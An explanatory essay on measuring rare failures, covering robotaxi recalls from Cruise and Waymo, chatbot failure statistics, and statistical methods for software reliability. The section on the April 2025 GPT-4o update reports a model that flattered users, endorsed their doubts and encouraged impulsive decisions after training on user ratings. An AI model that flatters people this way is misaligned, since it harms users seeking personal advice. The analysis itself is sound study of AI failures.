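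Another reason not to read much into the 1-in-20 surprise is that Cruise calculated the rate of this particular fault only because it had just caused a crash. Suppose the software had 20 unrelated faults, each of which caused a serious collision once in 100 million miles on average. The chance that at least one of them would cause a serious collision within 5 million miles is 63 percent, though nobody could have guessed which one.

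Cruise also made its estimate after the crash, so the crash could not test it. The company first spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and running simulations. Its report gives no earlier estimate, so there is no way to tell whether Cruise had misjudged the rate of this failure or had never listed it. Testing the range would have meant driving tens of millions of miles with the fault still in the software, and Cruise fixed the fault instead.

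Both the lowest and highest rates Cruise gave would be serious in a large fleet. Waymo reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, or over 200 million a year. A fault at those rates would cause between 2 and 20 such collisions over 200 million miles.

Cruise gave the estimate as one reason for taking its driverless cars off the road on October 26. Two days earlier, California had suspended the company's permit after accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) also blames the company's troubles partly on how it handled the aftermath.

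### School buses before and after the fix

A recall of driverless taxis is often a formal report of a defect that the company has already fixed with a software update. Waymo recalled its software twice in 2024, once after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix and once after another car hit a telephone pole. It issued another recall in May 2025 after its cars hit gates and chains. A recall in December 2025 concerned how its cars behaved around school buses, which American drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out.

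According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After stopping for a school bus, a car with the new software could now wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The millions of miles driven before the release therefore gave no evidence of how often this would happen.

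Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, five of them after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain all the violations, because school officials counted at least three after November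 17, according to The Washington Times (2025).

One later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026. A remote human assistant, prompted by the car's software to say whether the bus had its signals on, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Even a perfect repair to the August software might not have prevented this violation, so the number of illegally passed buses does not measure how well the repair worked.

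Waymo was also accepting some risk by then. The district had asked it to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka (2025) asked in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether the company would. The January violation happened at about 7:55 a.m., so Waymo was still operating while buses collected children. It knew this kind of failure existed, though it may have expected far fewer cases.

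In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

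The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the cars have been driving for much longer since then. If there were 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next eight months of school, 60 percent of the violations would have come after the fix, but the monthly average would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 4. Comparing the failure rates would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. Checking Waymo's belief that its cars had become better than human drivers would also require the rate at which human drivers pass stopped school buses.

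### Back on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, which exposed its passengers to a new mix of conditions. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo had paused freeway rides and made changes, and it began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

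On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

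The three cars near Burlingame belonged to one fleet and met the same closure, so they should not count as three independent failures. But the department said Waymo's cars had kept entering active construction zones after the earlier changes. Those repeated entries are better evidence that the changes had not solved the problem than a single closure is.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Waymo's main defence is that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. The counts below follow from the rates and reductions Waymo published for its 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

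| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo estimated the figures for human drivers from police-reported crashes and the total miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The figures for both Waymo and human drivers include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

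Many people never report a crash to the police, so Waymo also assumed that 32 percent of human injury crashes were missing from the records. This raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without the adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference either. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected with human drivers over the same distance. Even with so small a count, the long-run average for Waymo's cars over that distance is at most about nine, at 95 percent confidence.

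An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

Critics have several objections to the comparison with human drivers. One is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer because empty seats can't explain the fall in airbag deployments.

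The average human driver may also be too low a benchmark, because it includes people who are drunk or distracted and many who drive old cars. Waymo says that nobody publishes the data needed for a comparison with taxi drivers. For newer cars, it cites a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison addresses the age of the cars but doesn't exclude drunk drivers.

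Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results are therefore not evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain road, or even on a freeway, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a separate comparison.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars and their software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. The school-bus fault is an example. Waymo says that dividing its miles among software versions would leave too few for a reliable comparison. But at its average rate, Waymo should have about 34 injury crashes in a quarter's 50 million miles, which is enough to detect a doubling of the injury rate, though not a 10 percent rise.

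### A good average with bad surprises

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail in ways its developers did not foresee, because common kinds of crash make up most of the total. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. This difference accounts for almost half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided. A new fault that injured someone once every 50 million miles would have added about five crashes and lowered Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82.1 to 81.6 percent, a change too small to notice.

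Many failures don't appear in crash statistics. A car that wrongly passes a stopped school bus or enters a construction zone adds nothing to the count if it doesn't crash. These failures can be frequent in the situations where they occur and still be rare per mile. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 20,000 miles and wrongly passes 1 in 100 of them. That is one violation in 2 million miles, or 100 a year if the fleet drives 200 million miles a year. If one violation in 1,000 injured a child, the fault would add one crash to the statistics every ten years, on average. A school district with cameras on its buses could discover the fault much sooner.

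Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal. If each car drove as far as before and failed as often per mile, violations would rise from 100 a year to 500. To keep violations at 100, Waymo would have to cut the rate per mile to a fifth. Reimer told Sataua that to expand, the cars have "gotta be magnitudes safer". But a fleet driving a billion miles a year would also prevent about 3,100 injury crashes annually, if Waymo's comparison held and those miles replaced human driving.

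## Small failure rates among a billion chatbot users

Waymo publishes its mileage and crash counts, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Chatbot developers publish many percentages, but most measure something other than how often the chatbot fails, such as the share of users in distress, a score on deliberately hard questions, or an improvement over an older model, so multiplying them by the number of messages does not give the number of failures.

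### What OpenAI's percentages count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million that autumn. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million | People, at 1.2 billion |
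|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025. Its numbers may also be slightly too high, because OpenAI called the 1.2 billion a collective figure, which could include people who use its other products but not ChatGPT. One person can appear in several rows, so adding the rows doesn't give the total number of people affected.

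These figures describe users, not mistakes by the model. A person who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die by suicide counts towards the 0.15 percent whether ChatGPT answers well or badly. Even a perfect chatbot would have such users, because some people in any large population are in crisis. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms.

OpenAI's shares of messages are more useful than its shares of users for estimating exposure. About 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05 percent showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so these shares amount to about 250,000 and 1.25 million messages a day. The second share includes implicit signs, which the share of users in the table leaves out.

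All these shares could be quite inaccurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users would flag 560,000 of 800 million people even if nobody had symptoms. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more real cases. It also warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many of the answers in these conversations were bad. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65 percent in real conversations about mental health, but it did not give the rate before or after the update. If the older version had answered 1 in 10 of the 250,000 daily messages badly, a 65 percent reduction would have cut the number of bad answers from 25,000 a day to 8,750. If it had answered 1 in 100 badly, the same reduction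 would have cut the number from 2,500 a day to 875.

### Why scores on hard tests don't give a count

OpenAI reported that its new model fell short 8 percent of the time in one test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. As OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains, the company built such tests around cases its models were still getting wrong, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 8 percent is also a rate per answer, and one person may receive many answers in a week. For both reasons, 8 percent of 560,000, or about 45,000, is not a reliable estimate of how many people with signs of psychosis or mania ChatGPT fails each week.

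The tests don't reliably show even the size of an improvement. OpenAI gave results for three kinds of conversation:

| Kind of conversation | Failures on hard tests, before and after | Reduction on hard tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

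A developer who assumed the first result would carry over to real use would have expected failures to fall to about a ninth of their old level, but they fell only to about a third. The test and the real traffic contain different mixes of conversation, so the two reductions need not match. The hard tests are still useful because they produce more failures to study. A model that fails 8 percent of the time on them gives developers about 80 bad answers per 1,000 conversations, whereas a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT messages would probably contain nothing about psychosis.

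### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

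OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through its checks. OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talked to it before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the release checks included no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

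A larger trial would probably have produced the same result. People often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures how much they like a model may count flattery as an improvement. The same preference probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

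The flattery was too common to count as a rare failure. It was noticeable within days, and a test designed to detect it would probably have needed only a modest number of conversations. OpenAI knew that this kind of failure was possible but had not measured how often it happened in the version it was about to release.

OpenAI had also misjudged how people used ChatGPT. It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet formula, so the same rate of flattery does more damage as more people ask for personal advice.

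### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, worse in March and April 2026. Each change got past Anthropic's checks for a different reason.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that answers would be slightly worse on most tasks but arrive much sooner, and it accepted that tradeoff. It reversed the change on April 7, after users said they would rather wait for better answers. If the tests were right, the company had misjudged what its users wanted, not how often the model would fail.

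The second change was supposed to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. A user can easily leave a session idle for an hour over lunch, but few automated tests wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions run from the command line. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

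The third change, on April 16, told the model to limit its final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and its text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model solves 80 percent of tasks, its scores on two sets of 500 similar tasks can differ by 5 percentage points by chance. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this noise, but the problem still wouldn't show up in tests that don't depend on longer answers.

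Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline in quality. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found it hard to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not publish the share of sessions or answers affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many failures the changes caused.

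OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update", and Anthropic had felt confident about its word limits, but neither company's account gives a numerical forecast that can be compared with a measured rate. Both companies clearly missed something, though it is impossible to say by how much. OpenAI has since given outsiders a numerical forecast to check for its model GPT-5.4, and that forecast was 21 times too low.

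### Right once, or right every time

The failure rate for single answers is enough to calculate an expected number of failures, but it doesn't show whether they are spread over many users or fall repeatedly on a few. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured both the failure rate and how failures were distributed for easy questions. They started with 136 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had answered each one correctly. The researchers added three close variants of each question to make families of four, and had 18 models answer every version six times.

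The usual score is the share of individual answers that are right, and the five best models scored 96 to 98 percent. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four versions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this score. Each family has 24 answers, six for each version, and a single wrong one lowers the family's score from 100 percent to 33 percent, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers to that version are all correct.

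The table compares these scores with two simple predictions from the single-answer score. One is the expected number of failures in 100,000 questions like those in the test. The other is the chance of answering 16 unrelated questions all correctly on one try each, which is the single-answer score raised to the 16th power.

| Model | Single answer right | Failures per 100,000 | All 16 right within a family | 16 unrelated questions all right |
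|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 2,200 | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 3,200 | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 6,600 | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 8,800 | 63.0% | 23% |

The stricter score looks bad next to the single-answer score, but it is much better than the score for 16 unrelated questions because wrong answers cluster on particular questions. If a model consistently gets one version of a question wrong, asking that version four times produces four failures in the same family and doesn't affect the other families.

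Suppose a million people each ask GPT-6.2 Astra 16 questions from this test. Together they would be expected to get about 352,000 wrong answers, however they choose their questions. If each person asks 16 unrelated questions, about 300,000 people get at least one wrong answer. If each person asks the four versions of one question four times, only about 76,000 people do, but they get between four and five wrong answers each on average. To predict the number of complaints, a developer needs to know which pattern is closer to real use.

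Kelly and colleagues emphasise that small differences between models become large ones when consistency matters. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on the stricter score, which requires all 16 answers to be right. But the ratio of their failure rates hardly changes: Opus 5.5 fails about four times as often as Astra on single answers and about five times as often on the stricter score.

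### Failures that repeat and failures that come and go

A wrong answer can come from a question the model nearly always gets wrong or from one it gets wrong only occasionally. GPT-6.2 Astra got all of four answers right on 97.5 percent of prompts and at least one of four right on 97.9 percent, so it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only about 0.4 percent. For nearly every prompt, the elicitation probability of a wrong answer was therefore close to either 0 or 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the main comparison, gave a mixture on 31 percent of prompts.

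Asking again rarely fixes a mistake by a model like Astra, so the number of failures in real use depends almost entirely on how often people send the prompts it gets wrong. Forecasting that number would require a good operational profile. With a model like Flash-Lite, a second try might well fix a wrong answer, and repeated tests of the same prompt would help to estimate how often it fails. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found that consistent failures and occasional ones each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall on the stricter score.

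The clusters are surprisingly narrow. When one of the best 12 models made any mistake in a family, it had trouble with only one of the four versions 61 to 85 percent of the time. A developer who tests one wording of a question therefore learns little about the other three. But different models often fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced 11. A second model is therefore a poor backup on such questions. Independently written programs similarly fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

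None of these rates applies to everyday conversations, because Kelly and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. Sixteen of the 18 models compared were newer than the questions, so the researchers had not picked questions that those models failed. But the questions were still of a kind that gives models trouble. About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved judging objects in pictures, so a user who mostly sends text would see fewer failures than the scores suggest.

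People are not perfect at these questions either. On the 136 starting questions, working without tools, they were right 90.8 percent of the time.

### What counts as a failure

The number of failures also depends on which answers the developer counts as failures. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because their questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its stricter score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent.

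When a request is harmful, the developer wants a refusal, and the choice of definition can matter far more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested several models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, covering subjects such as fraud, weapons and privacy. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, for 9,000 answers per model. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which minimizes variation in their answers. Another model sorted the answers into categories.

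Broadwater used three increasingly broad definitions of failure to project how many failures two small models would produce in 100,000 uses.

| Answers counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma's count relative to GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 times |
| Also answers that don't explicitly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 times |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 times |

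Using the broadest definition of failure instead of the narrowest multiplies Gemma's count by 3.6 and GPT-OSS's by 6.2 for the same outputs. Gemma often failed to refuse explicitly but never produced gibberish, and GPT-OSS did the reverse. A company choosing between them would therefore find Gemma 2.5 to 11 times as bad as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

The middle category is the most debatable. If a user asks for help with a scam and the model explains how people can protect themselves, the answer counts as a failure under this definition unless the model also says that it won't help with the scam. A developer might reasonably count that as a good answer. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen decisions by the judging model by hand, but recommended a separate check of answers near this boundary because the failure rates are so sensitive to it.

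Failure rates can also depend on temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied when raised. When Broadwater raised it from 0 to 0.8, GPT-OSS's failure rate under the broadest definition fell from about 8 percent to about 3 percent, which would lower a projection for 100,000 uses by about 5,000 failures. The other models' rates changed little, so developers can't safely correct for temperature with a single factor.

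Broadwater also argues that standard safety tests, which collect only a few answers per prompt, understate how often models fail. With three answers to each of the same 90 prompts, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. But repeating a prompt makes the average score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The paper's scoring rules give half a point for an answer that doesn't explicitly refuse. Under those rules, the results from 100 answers per prompt imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, so something other than the number of answers must have differed between the two tests. A separate, sounder point is that repetition reveals more prompts on which a model sometimes fails.

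Even experts disagree about which answers are bad. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI's estimated 65 percent reduction was in answers that did not "fully comply" with its guidelines, which could include both dangerous answers and safe ones with minor omissions. If the two kinds fell by different amounts, the overall reduction would not show how many dangerous answers remained.

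Broadwater's projections are for 100,000 prompts like those in the benchmark, not 100,000 ordinary messages. Suppose a chatbot based on GPT-OSS handled a billion messages a day, and 1 in 1,000 was a request of this kind. It would give about 12,600 harmful answers a day to those requests. Under the broadest definition of failure, the daily count would be about 78,000, plus any gibberish in its answers to the other 999 million messages.

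## What a clean test record proves

Broadwater could project thousands of harmful answers because its tests had produced some. A developer whose tests all pass has only the number of tests to work with. The rule of three uses that number to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Researchers have looked for ways to conclude more from the same record, but each requires an extra assumption.

### A billion hours without a failure

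The target most often quoted for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. This figure assumes that each aircraft flies about ten hours a day, and it covers only one of the many critical systems on each aircraft.

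By the rule of three, it takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine, to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A machine that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even 10,000 machines running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

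Testing can go faster if the real system spends most of its time waiting for input. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes about 16 months. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. This made other doubts more important, such as whether the test program correctly recognises a failure. If an automatic checker overlooks half of a chatbot's failures, 30 million clean tests give an upper bound on the failure rate of 2 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10 million. If it always overlooks one kind of failure, the tests give no bound for that kind.

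Developers usually fix bugs as they find them, so they might try to predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly it improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. One program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

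Improvement also slows at much more ordinary failure rates. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

### What the assessor already believed

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it on the test results. Their simplest assessor considers all failure rates equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, a rate of λ failures an hour becomes less plausible in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates gives:

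t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another clean run as long as the last one is therefore 50 percent. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure must already have seen a billion failure-free hours. By the same formula, a chatbot that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting through a billion messages without one.

An assessor who wants to claim more from the same tests has to start with more confidence in the system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a prior that would give even odds of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure. With one prior that worked, the assessor put the chance at 45.8 percent before testing began, so the tests added only about four percentage points.

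That prior needs its own evidence. A company might cite its record of producing extremely reliable software with the same development method. For someone who knows nothing else about the method, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed, so ten successes give 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance that the method has failed this time is far too large to ignore in a claim about one failure in a billion hours. Companies also seldom have enough records to show that their earlier products were that reliable.

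Aviation guidance set no numerical failure rate for software, because nobody could verify one, and relied on good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini later complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit of this kind, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

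### The worst belief that fits

Few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 90 percent confidence that the rate is at most one in a million. The analysis then finds the prior that leads to the worst conclusion among all those that fit the statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for software that handles one demand at a time.

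Suppose the assessor makes this statement about the chatbot and has no view on the other 10 percent. At worst, there is a 10 percent chance that the chatbot always fails, so the expected failure rate before testing is about 10 percent. The chatbot then passes 10,000 tests. One that always fails could not pass them, and one that fails once in 1,000 messages would pass them all only about once in 22,000 attempts. One that fails once in 100,000 messages would probably pass, but it would do less damage in use.

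The worst rate lies between these, at about 1 in 9,500. A chatbot with that rate has a 35 percent chance of passing every test, so the clean record lowers its probability from 10 percent to 3.8 percent. The worst-case expected failure rate is then:

0.962 × 0.000001 + 0.0378 × 0.000105 ≈ 0.0000049

At a billion messages a day, that is about 4,900 failures. The answer depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence, even though the 10,000 tests are the same:

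| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Worst-case expected failures a day |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28,800 |
| 90% | 4,900 |
| 99% | 1,400 |

A million clean tests would lower the middle figure to about 1,040, but no number of tests could bring it below 1,000, because the assessor never said how far below one in a million the failure rate might be.

The figure of 4,900 is also an average that would probably never occur. The worst prior gives a 96 percent chance of 1,000 failures a day and a 4 percent chance of about 105,000.

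Assuming less about the failure probability before testing can greatly increase the number of tests required. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who wants a 99 percent chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor considers all failure probabilities equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure probability, the requirement rises to 46,861.

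If an assessor has stated only one threshold, as in the chatbot example, a single failure can make the method useless. The worst prior then assigns the 90 percent probability to a perfect chatbot, which the failure rules out, and the remaining 10 percent to one that practically always fails. No number of later successes can raise the worst-case chance of a correct answer above zero. Salako and Muhammad don't consider this too pessimistic, since the assessor gave no reason to exclude it. To avoid this result, the assessor needs evidence for a more detailed statement, including some probability that the software is very reliable but imperfect.

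These calculations assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and shows that more clean tests can lower the confidence an assessor can conservatively claim if their earlier evidence is weak. A reliable system would produce a long clean run, but so could an unreliable one if each test closely resembled the last.

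### The most damaging faults that testing can miss

In the chatbot example, the worst failure rate was close to one divided by the number of tests. The same tradeoff, in which frequent failures are easier to find and rare ones do less damage, leads to a bound that requires no prior for the failure rate. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) derives such a bound from an estimate of how many faults the program contains.

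Imagine that a program has N faults when testing begins. Developers run it for t hours in realistic conditions and correctly fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures an hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of surviving the test. If it survives, it goes on causing λ failures an hour. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is therefore:

λ × e^(−λt)

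The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt) × e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. At that rate, the contribution is 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. More frequent faults contribute less because testing usually removes them, and rarer ones contribute less because they seldom cause failures. No fault can contribute more than this on average, so for all N faults together:

expected failure rate ≤ N / (e × t)

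For a program with 1,000 faults and 100 machine-years of testing, the bound is 1,000/(2.718 × 100), or about 3.7 failures a year for each user. With the mix of frequent and rare faults that Adams found, the calculated rate is about one a year. The bound is 3.5 times that rate, but a developer could have used it without knowing how often any of the faults caused failures.

The bound doesn't make extreme targets much easier to reach. A program with a single fault would need about 370 million hours of testing to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The developer gains much more from good evidence that the program probably has no faults. Bishop and Bloomfield compared their results with those of Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who considers all failure rates equally likely:

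| Assumption before testing | Chance of another clean run as long as the test | Chance of a clean run 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 50% | 1% |
| 10% chance of one fault, otherwise none | at least 97.5% | at least 90% |

The test record is the same in both rows. The difference comes from the belief that the program is probably perfect, which is hard to justify for complex software.

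The bound also depends on developers noticing every failure and fixing its cause without adding new faults. If a fault has to cause three failures before anyone fixes it, the bound is three times as high. The bound limits an average, so an individual program can exceed it. A single fault with the worst possible rate has a 37 percent chance of surviving the test, and if it does, the program's failure rate is 2.7 times the bound.

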